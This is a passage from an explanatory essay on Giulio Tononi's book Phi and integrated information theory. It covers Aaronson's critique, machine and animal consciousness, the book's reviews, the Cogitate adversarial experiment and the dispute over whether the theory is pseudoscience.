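A small example shows how easily this reaches its maximum. Suppose a system holds two numbers, a and b, each from 0 to 4, and its arithmetic wraps round to 0 after 4. At each step it replaces a with a + b, and b with a + 2b. If a is random and b is fixed, a + 2b can take any of the five values, which is log₂ 5 or about 2.3 bits. If b is random and a is fixed, the same is true of a + b. The total is about 4.6 bits, the most that two such numbers can hold.

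Aaronson's full example does this with n numbers, treating them as the coefficients of a polynomial and replacing them with the polynomial's values at n points. Wherever one cuts the system, each side influences the other as much as its size allows. Tononi's rule for comparing cuts of different sizes then rates them all equally, which leaves Φ undefined. Aaronson avoided this by discarding half the outputs and duplicating the rest, and Φ then came to half of all the information in the system. He had reduced the integration to get a large official value of Φ, which he took as a sign that the definition was fragile.

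Φ in this system grows without limit as n increases. Aaronson argued that with about 10^14 numbers, Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain. Yet the system only evaluates a polynomial, as the error-correcting codes on CDs and DVDs do.

He also considered two possible objections. Real logic gates have only a few connections each, but he pointed to sparse networks, called expander graphs, that spread information widely with as few as three wires per gate. The calculation also runs in one direction, but feeding the outputs back in as the next inputs would fix that. He did not calculate Φ for a physical circuit, but Tononi did not base his defence on that omission.

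Aaronson published Tononi's 14-page reply and answered it in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted that a large expander network would be conscious and added that a flat square grid would be too. His grid is made of XOR gates, which switch on when exactly one of their two inputs is on. Aaronson estimated that the Φ of such a grid is roughly the square root of the number of gates, so a grid with 10,000 times as many gates would have about 100 times the Φ. A single line of gates would have a very low Φ however long it was.

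Tononi defended the grid by arguing that science often overturns common sense and that neurological facts should be the main test of a theory. Aaronson replied that people need some clear cases to know what they are measuring. If a new thermometer showed boiling water to be colder than ice, they would reject the thermometer. He also pointed out that Tononi relied on such a case himself when he counted it in IIT's favour that the cerebellum has low integration and is not conscious. If we can't use common sense to rule out a conscious grid, we can't use it to rule out that the cerebellum has its own consciousness, separate from the one that speaks.

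A reader of Aaronson's blog defended Tononi on this point. Patients' reports show that the cerebellum contributes little to the consciousness they can report, and IIT should be able to identify the boundary of that consciousness. The cerebellum is therefore still evidence about where a person's complex ends. But it does not show that everything outside the complex with a low Φ lacks experience, or that everything with a high Φ has it, and the conclusions about grids and computers depend on those claims.

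Tononi's most original argument was about looking at a blank wall. The experience seems empty, but it contains many places, each left or right of others, near to them or far away. Tononi argued that some physical mechanism must account for these relations, and that a grid has the right structure. Aaronson answered that looking at a rope is also an experience of ordered places, yet IIT denies that a line of gates is conscious. Even if grid-like areas of the cortex produce the experience of space, they do so within a brain, and the conclusion that a grid on its own would experience anything depends on the rest of IIT.

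It is also unclear what it would mean for a grid to be more conscious than a person. A critic quoted in Scientific American's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"* points out that IIT's supporters cannot mean that the grid has more or louder experiences than a person.

The grid explains why the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, describes IIT as potentially very liberal about machine consciousness, even though Tononi denies that conventional computers are significantly conscious. On this theory, some existing AI systems already have a little consciousness, and engineers could easily design others with as much as they wanted. Schwitzgebel recalls that advocates of global workspace theory, a leading rival, argued in 2017 that a few simple changes could make self-driving cars conscious. IIT, by contrast, implies that those cars would not be significantly conscious if they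 ran on conventional computers.

Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone will know which theory of consciousness is right before there are thousands or millions of disputed AI systems. He lists unity among the features that may or may not be essential to consciousness, and argues that neither introspection nor the analysis of concepts can show which ones are. This directly challenges IIT, whose supporters take the unity of every experience to be immediate and irrefutable. If introspection shows only that human experience is usually unified, a machine with no integrated information could still be conscious in a way unlike ours.

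### Animals, fetuses and failing brains

According to Koch, Tononi holds in Part III that animals are conscious in varying degrees, that a fetus can be conscious to some extent, and that consciousness ends in dementia and death. Galileo also meets a frightened bat and Thomas Nagel, the philosopher who asked what it is like to be a bat. The Los Angeles critic reports that Tononi is not much troubled that we cannot answer Nagel's question, since bats and humans each have their own qualia.

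Identifying consciousness with a quantity, Φ, implies that it comes in degrees, but not how much of it each animal has. Tononi and Koch think all mammals probably have some experience because their brains and behaviour resemble ours, an argument that does not need Φ. The honeybee is a harder case. It has about 800,000 neurons, in circuits up to ten times as dense as those of the mammalian cortex. On Tononi and Koch's theory, whether it is conscious depends on whether the relevant part of its brain is more like the cortex or the cerebellum, and they cannot say which.

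The claim about the fetus is weaker than it sounds, because showing that a fetus has some consciousness establishes little if even a photodiode can have a trace of it. The important question is how much the fetus has, and nobody can calculate that. Aaronson remarked that a theory able to sort conscious systems from unconscious ones would reduce the debates over abortion and animal rights to calculation. But even with an exact value of Φ, people would still need an ethical premise to decide how much consciousness gives a being a right to life.

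If consciousness is integrated information, it ends at death, because neurons that no longer affect one another cannot form a complex. The Frenchman of Part I, who thinks that consciousness does not need a brain, would reject that premise and so would not have to accept the conclusion. Dementia is less clear-cut. Tononi and Koch describe consciousness as waning in dementia, as it does in drowsiness, which suggests a gradual loss. Memory loss alone does not end consciousness, since Veronica lost her memory and remained conscious. Only measuring how integrated a patient's brain still is could show when, or whether, experience stops before death.

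### The Master's experiment

Koch calls the Master one of the most chilling characters in the book. The Master combines the officer of Kafka's *In the Penal Colony*, a story about an execution machine, with Dostoyevsky's Grand Inquisitor. He is obsessed with creating perfect, never-ending pain by manipulating the information in a brain. Koch summarizes the lesson as being that hell is all in the mind.

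If experience depends only on what happens in the brain, the Master could cause agony in an uninjured body by controlling its neurons closely enough. Most theories of consciousness allow this, so it could be possible even if IIT is partly wrong. Tononi adds that pain is a particular shape of integrated information, which the Master would have to produce and sustain. Nobody has worked out that shape or shown how it would differ from the shape of pleasure. Φ measures how much consciousness there is, not how bad the experience feels, so a grid that experienced only empty space could have a huge Φ without suffering.

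Under IIT, however, the Master could not torture a brain simulated on a conventional computer. Tononi wrote in his reply, as quoted by a reader of Aaronson's blog, that a computer simulating Aaronson's entire brain would be unconscious, though it would report the same things as Aaronson. A simulated victim would therefore beg for mercy but feel nothing. If the theory is wrong, people who relied on it would ignore real suffering. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in either direction would be serious, since people might enslave machines that feel or spend limited resources on machines that do not.

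In a 2017 article quoted by Engineering Ethics Blog's *If you're reading this, you're conscious of reading*, Tononi and Koch wrote that a highly conscious neuromorphic (brain-like) machine would have intrinsic rights, including a right to life and well-being. Nothing in the definition of Φ implies such rights. The claim also fits badly with Tononi's answer to Aaronson, because if a high Φ were enough for a right to life, a large enough grid of XOR gates would have one too. Tononi could avoid this by basing rights on the capacity to suffer, but he would then need an account of pain, which the theory does not yet have.

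## How did reviewers receive the book, and have its claims held up?

*Phi* came out in August 2012, and most of its first reviewers judged it as a piece of writing. Publishers Weekly called it "a visual delight" that May, and Kirkus Reviews found it challenging and rewarding. In the Wall Street Journal that October, Eagleman called it a masterwork and said the only comparable poem about science he could think of was Lucretius's two-thousand-year-old *On the Nature of Things*. He left open whether the theory is correct.

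Koch reviewed the book for Nature in August 2012, praising its originality and predicting that the theory would prove correct. He was not a neutral judge, since he and Tononi had written about conscious machines together in 2008, and Hunt calls him Tononi's "regular collaborator".

Reviewers who criticised the book's form complained mainly that it hides the theory. Daisy Yuhas, in Scientific American's *MIND Reviews* (September 2012), wrote that Tononi's reliance on metaphor gives his explanations "an oblique, hazy quality", and that the sceptical notes add another voice to the confusion. Library Journal said the book might be too abstract for literal-minded readers, but that the fable of the two cities was effective. Even Eagleman thought a couple of chapters overwrought.

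Yuhas's summary suggests that she had a point. She writes that Galileo thinks the camera isn't conscious because a brain can handle more information. But according to the publisher's table of contents, the lesson of the camera chapter is that the sensor's repertoire is "perhaps larger than Galileo's". Galileo bases his argument on integration, which Yuhas mentions only afterwards. Stix (2012), in *Recommended*, another notice in Scientific American, wrote that the tally of the brain's bits is more than the sum of their parts. No tally can be, since Φ is what remains after subtracting the tally. These are slips in short notices, but both concern the book's central idea.

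Etzel Cardeña also reviewed the book, for the journal PsycCRITIQUES, in *The Tononi comedy* (2013).

### Why am I this subject?

The critic for the Los Angeles Review of Books objected that Tononi calls both integrated information and consciousness irreducible, but that the word means different things in the two cases. Information is irreducible when every way of dividing a system loses some of it, which an outside observer could in principle check. The critic apparently considers consciousness irreducible because each consciousness belongs to a particular subject.

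The objection resembles Alturi's unanswered question about why indivisibility should matter for consciousness. Tononi could reply that two different ideas can turn out to describe one thing, as "water" and "H₂O" do. But chemists had independent evidence that water is H₂O, and an adjective that fits both consciousness and integrated information doesn't provide that kind of evidence.

The critic then draws on Nagel to argue that the deepest puzzle is why there is more than one consciousness. On this view, no objective account of the universe could explain why I am me and you are you. The critic paraphrases Tononi as answering that qualia belong to me if they are "sort of me-shaped", and calls this "woefully insufficient".

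This criticism is a little unfair to the book. J. compares consciousness to a house with a single owner, so there is a separate subject wherever Φ has a separate peak. That may be false, but it explains how there can be several subjects. No theory that describes the world from outside can explain why one of them is me, so this gap is no reason to prefer a rival. There is also probably nothing left to explain once we know which brain the question comes from.

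### Consciousness everywhere

*Book review* (2012), on the blog Minds and Brains, argued that the theory is a modern form of panpsychism, the view that consciousness, at least in some minimal form, is found throughout nature, because it gives a photodiode one bit of experience. Hunt drew the same conclusion in 2013, but he favours panpsychism and wanted Tononi to admit to it. He argued that everything affects something else, so everything is integrated with its surroundings to some degree and has a Φ above zero. When the two talked, Tononi denied that all things have some Φ and avoided the label, which, according to Hunt, he considered bad politics.

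The book comes close to Hunt's view in Part II, where one lesson describes the universe as "mostly dark", with its largest stars closer than one thinks. But Hunt's argument is incomplete, because something can interact with its surroundings without being integrated. Every photodiode in the camera responds to light, but the sensor as a whole has a Φ of zero.

Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues nevertheless largely agree with Hunt in *Integrated information theory* (2026). On their reading, every piece of matter belongs at each moment to exactly one conscious entity, and these entities fill space and time without gaps. Nearly all of them are what Tononi's group has called "ontological dust", with almost no content. Barrett and colleagues derive this from the rule that conscious entities never overlap, but that rule alone would allow gaps. Ruling out gaps also requires every piece of matter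 to belong to something with integrated information above zero, which Tononi apparently would not grant Hunt.

Barrett and colleagues do not think panpsychism is a problem for IIT. The usual materialist alternative is also hard to believe, because it requires matter without experience to produce experience when suitably arranged, and nobody has explained how. This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects IIT only because its conclusion sounds absurd, but it gives no positive reason to believe that dust has experiences, and dust could not report them if it did.

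Hunt also finds it unnatural to draw the boundary between one consciousness and the next by counting only the set of elements with the highest Φ. He would instead derive the boundaries from the limited speed at which causes travel, since only so much can influence an entity within the shortest unit of time. But the regions that can influence two neighbouring points overlap almost completely, so a speed limit could not separate one mind from another without a further rule like Tononi's.

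Hunt is right that Tononi's rule needs a better defence. Barrett and colleagues consider it reasonable but concede that it is arguably the only one of the theory's axioms that is not obvious from introspection. The rule also makes a system's consciousness depend on what is around it. Suppose surgeons joined two people's brains one fibre at a time. At some point the integration of the joined system would exceed that of either brain, and under the rule two people would become one, although almost nothing inside either brain had changed. This fits badly with another axiom, that an experience exists for itself.

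### A number nobody has calculated

The New York Journal of Books reviewer observed that the book never really calculates Φ, or even estimates it. Galileo works out that the camera's value is zero, but he never gives one for a brain. Fourteen years later, Barrett and colleagues report that nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system. They argue that the current formula gives no value at all for a brain.

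The formula requires the probability of each possible next state, given only the present one. In the small networks that Tononi's group has analysed, the present state determines these probabilities. In a brain, as scientists usually model it, they also depend on earlier states. For example, two neurons may both be silent now, but the one that fired a moment ago is harder to set off again.

The theory also requires researchers to try every way of dividing the brain into units, time into steps and activity into states, and to use the combination that gives the highest value, but nobody has investigated how to do that. Finally, the formula initially treats all states as equally likely, which is impossible for a quantity such as voltage if it varies continuously and has no fixed limits. A faster computer would not solve these problems, and Barrett and colleagues take no position on whether a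 revised formula could.

Researchers have measured substitutes for Φ. The most successful is the perturbational complexity index (PCI). To measure it, an experimenter stimulates the cortex with a magnetic pulse and records the response with electrodes on the scalp. In deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in unconscious patients, the response stays near the point of stimulation and looks much the same at every electrode. In conscious people, it spreads further and varies more. PCI is reliably lower in deep sleep and anaesthesia than in wakefulness, and clinicians have used it to assess patients with brain injuries.

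These results support Tononi's account of dreamless sleep far better than Galileo's conversation with the sleepy Frenchman does. But Barrett and colleagues call PCI a proxy for Φ rather than an "approximation", because nobody can tell how far it is from the true value. They compare using PCI to using gross domestic product as a guide to a country's standard of living. The findings also fit weaker versions of IIT and arguably some rival theories, although Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone would have invented PCI without IIT.

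Reviewing the book in 2012, the writer Piero Scaruffi dismissed Φ as "hardly more than a personal belief", though he granted that some kind of integration is obviously important for thinking. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) has made that idea precise and medically useful, but it doesn't show that consciousness is integrated information, which is the claim Scaruffi doubted.

Researchers have made some progress on the book's claim that the quality of an experience is a shape, without calculating Φ. In a row of three connected units, A, B and C, the pair A and B contributes to the shape because the two can't be separated without cutting a connection, while A and C contribute nothing as a pair because they have no direct connection. In a two-dimensional grid, the sets of units that contribute are therefore unbroken patches, and Tononi and a colleague showed in 2019 that these patches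 overlap in the same pattern as the regions of a visual field. In 2024 his group proposed that a chain of units connected in one direction could similarly account for the feeling that time flows.

Barrett and colleagues count this as a notable achievement, since no other major theory has explained these features of experience. So far, however, the experience has been matched only to an idealised network. Finding the predicted wiring in the brain areas responsible for seeing space, but not in other areas, would be evidence for IIT, though a rival theorist could still argue that the wiring represents space without being the experience of it.

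### The Cogitate test

In 2018 a group of researchers who later called themselves the Cogitate Consortium began to plan a direct test of IIT against global neuronal workspace theory. According to the workspace theory, people become conscious of something when regions at the front of the brain broadcast it to the rest. Supporters of both theories, including Tononi and Koch, agreed beforehand on the predictions and on what would count as failure. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues published the results in Nature in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

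The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each image appeared in one of three orientations and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers measured blood flow in the brains of 120 participants and magnetic fields in 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. The experiment tested whether activity in particular regions matched what people saw for as long as they saw it. It did not compare conscious with unconscious perception, because all the images were easy to see.

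The measurements did not include Φ. IIT's supporters based their predictions on the view that the main complex lies towards the back of the cortex. Frick's notes in the book place it less specifically, in "a large expanse of the cerebral system".

| Prediction by IIT's supporters | Result |
|---|---|
| The back of the cortex carries the most information about the image, and the prefrontal cortex adds nothing | Supported. Electrode recordings distinguished faces from objects with over 95% accuracy at the back and about 70% in the prefrontal cortex. Combining the two did not help. |
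| Activity at the back continues for as long as the image is visible | Partly supported. Information about the kind of image lasted, but information about a face's orientation faded after half a second. |
| Areas that respond to faces or objects stay synchronised with early visual areas | Not supported. Synchrony was brief and occurred only at low frequencies. |

IIT passed the duration test partly because the scoring was lenient. Success with any one feature of the image was enough, and only 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex tracked how long the image lasted. Information about the face's orientation faded, which poses a difficulty for IIT because people presumably went on seeing which way the face was turned.

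The failed prediction about synchrony matters most because, as Ferrante and colleagues point out, it is more distinctive of IIT than the predictions about location and duration, which several other theories share. The electrodes detected no lasting synchrony, which could be because only 12 were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. But the magnetic recordings, which don't depend on where surgeons place electrodes, showed none either.

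The workspace theory did no better. Its supporters expected a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes in the main analysis showed that pattern.

Neither failure refutes a theory's core claims. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could revise their claims about brain regions without changing the mathematics. Tononi could therefore accept every result in the table and still maintain that consciousness is integrated information.

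### The charge of pseudoscience

The consortium announced its results in June 2023. That September, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* quotes their argument that the experiments tested "idiosyncratic predictions" with no real logical connection to the theory's core. They wanted the label to stand until someone could test the theory as a whole. They also objected that IIT attributes consciousness to inactive grids of logic gates, brain tissue grown in a dish, very early fetuses and perhaps plants. They worried about the theory's influence on the care of coma patients and on abortion.

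Some of the people involved had their own theories to defend. Hakwan Lau, who helped write the letter, has developed a rival theory. Zimmer (2025) reported in the New York Times that Lau had already recommended against the Cogitate paper as a reviewer for Nature. The philosopher Daniel Dennett signed the letter, although he had expressed some sympathy for IIT when Hunt asked him about it about a decade earlier. Erik Hoel, who defended the theory, later joined Tononi in writing a formal reply.

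Hoel said that there was nothing wild about the idea that human brain tissue in a dish might be conscious, and that a grid would have only a bare awareness of space. Barrett and colleagues develop the second point, arguing that because an inactive grid never changes state, its experience would always be of empty space, and its consciousness would therefore be minimal however high its Φ. This makes the idea of a conscious grid easier to accept, but it means giving up the book's claim that Φ measures how conscious something is.

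The philosopher David Chalmers, a co-author of the Cogitate paper, thought IIT had many problems but compared the signatories' use of the word "pseudoscience" to dropping a nuclear bomb on a regional dispute. According to Nautilus, nearly half of the respondents to a survey at the field's main conference considered IIT definitely or probably promising.

The dispute moved to Nature Neuroscience in 2025. *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz, Cheng et al., 2025) argued that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle. *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* (Tononi, Albantakis et al., 2025) replied that the attack exposed a crisis in the dominant view of the mind as computation, which IIT challenges by starting from experience. *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* (Gomez-Marin and Seth, 2025) assessed the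 charge and considered what the field could learn from the dispute.

The critics are right that nobody can check whether or not a grid has experiences, but the same difficulty applies to any theory general enough to cover machines. Their case is stronger for the brain. Barrett and colleagues argue that Φ has no defined value for a brain. If they are right, no experiment on brains can yet test the claim that consciousness is integrated information. That is a serious defect in the current formula, though Tononi may be able to repair it.

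"Pseudoscience" suggests a worse fault, a refusal to risk being wrong. But Tononi and Koch agreed in advance to conditions under which their predictions would fail, and both co-wrote the paper reporting that one did. It is less clear whether they will change their minds. Lau told Zimmer that the results did not seem to have affected either theory.

*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later paper that discusses the Cogitate results, argues that the deeper problem is the measurements, partly because rival theories share some of the predictions the measurements were meant to test. In February 2026, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, again including Tononi and Koch, published *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, a plan for experiments in monkeys and mice. Ferrante and colleagues had suggested that animal studies could complement their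 own work, which had no recordings of single neurons.
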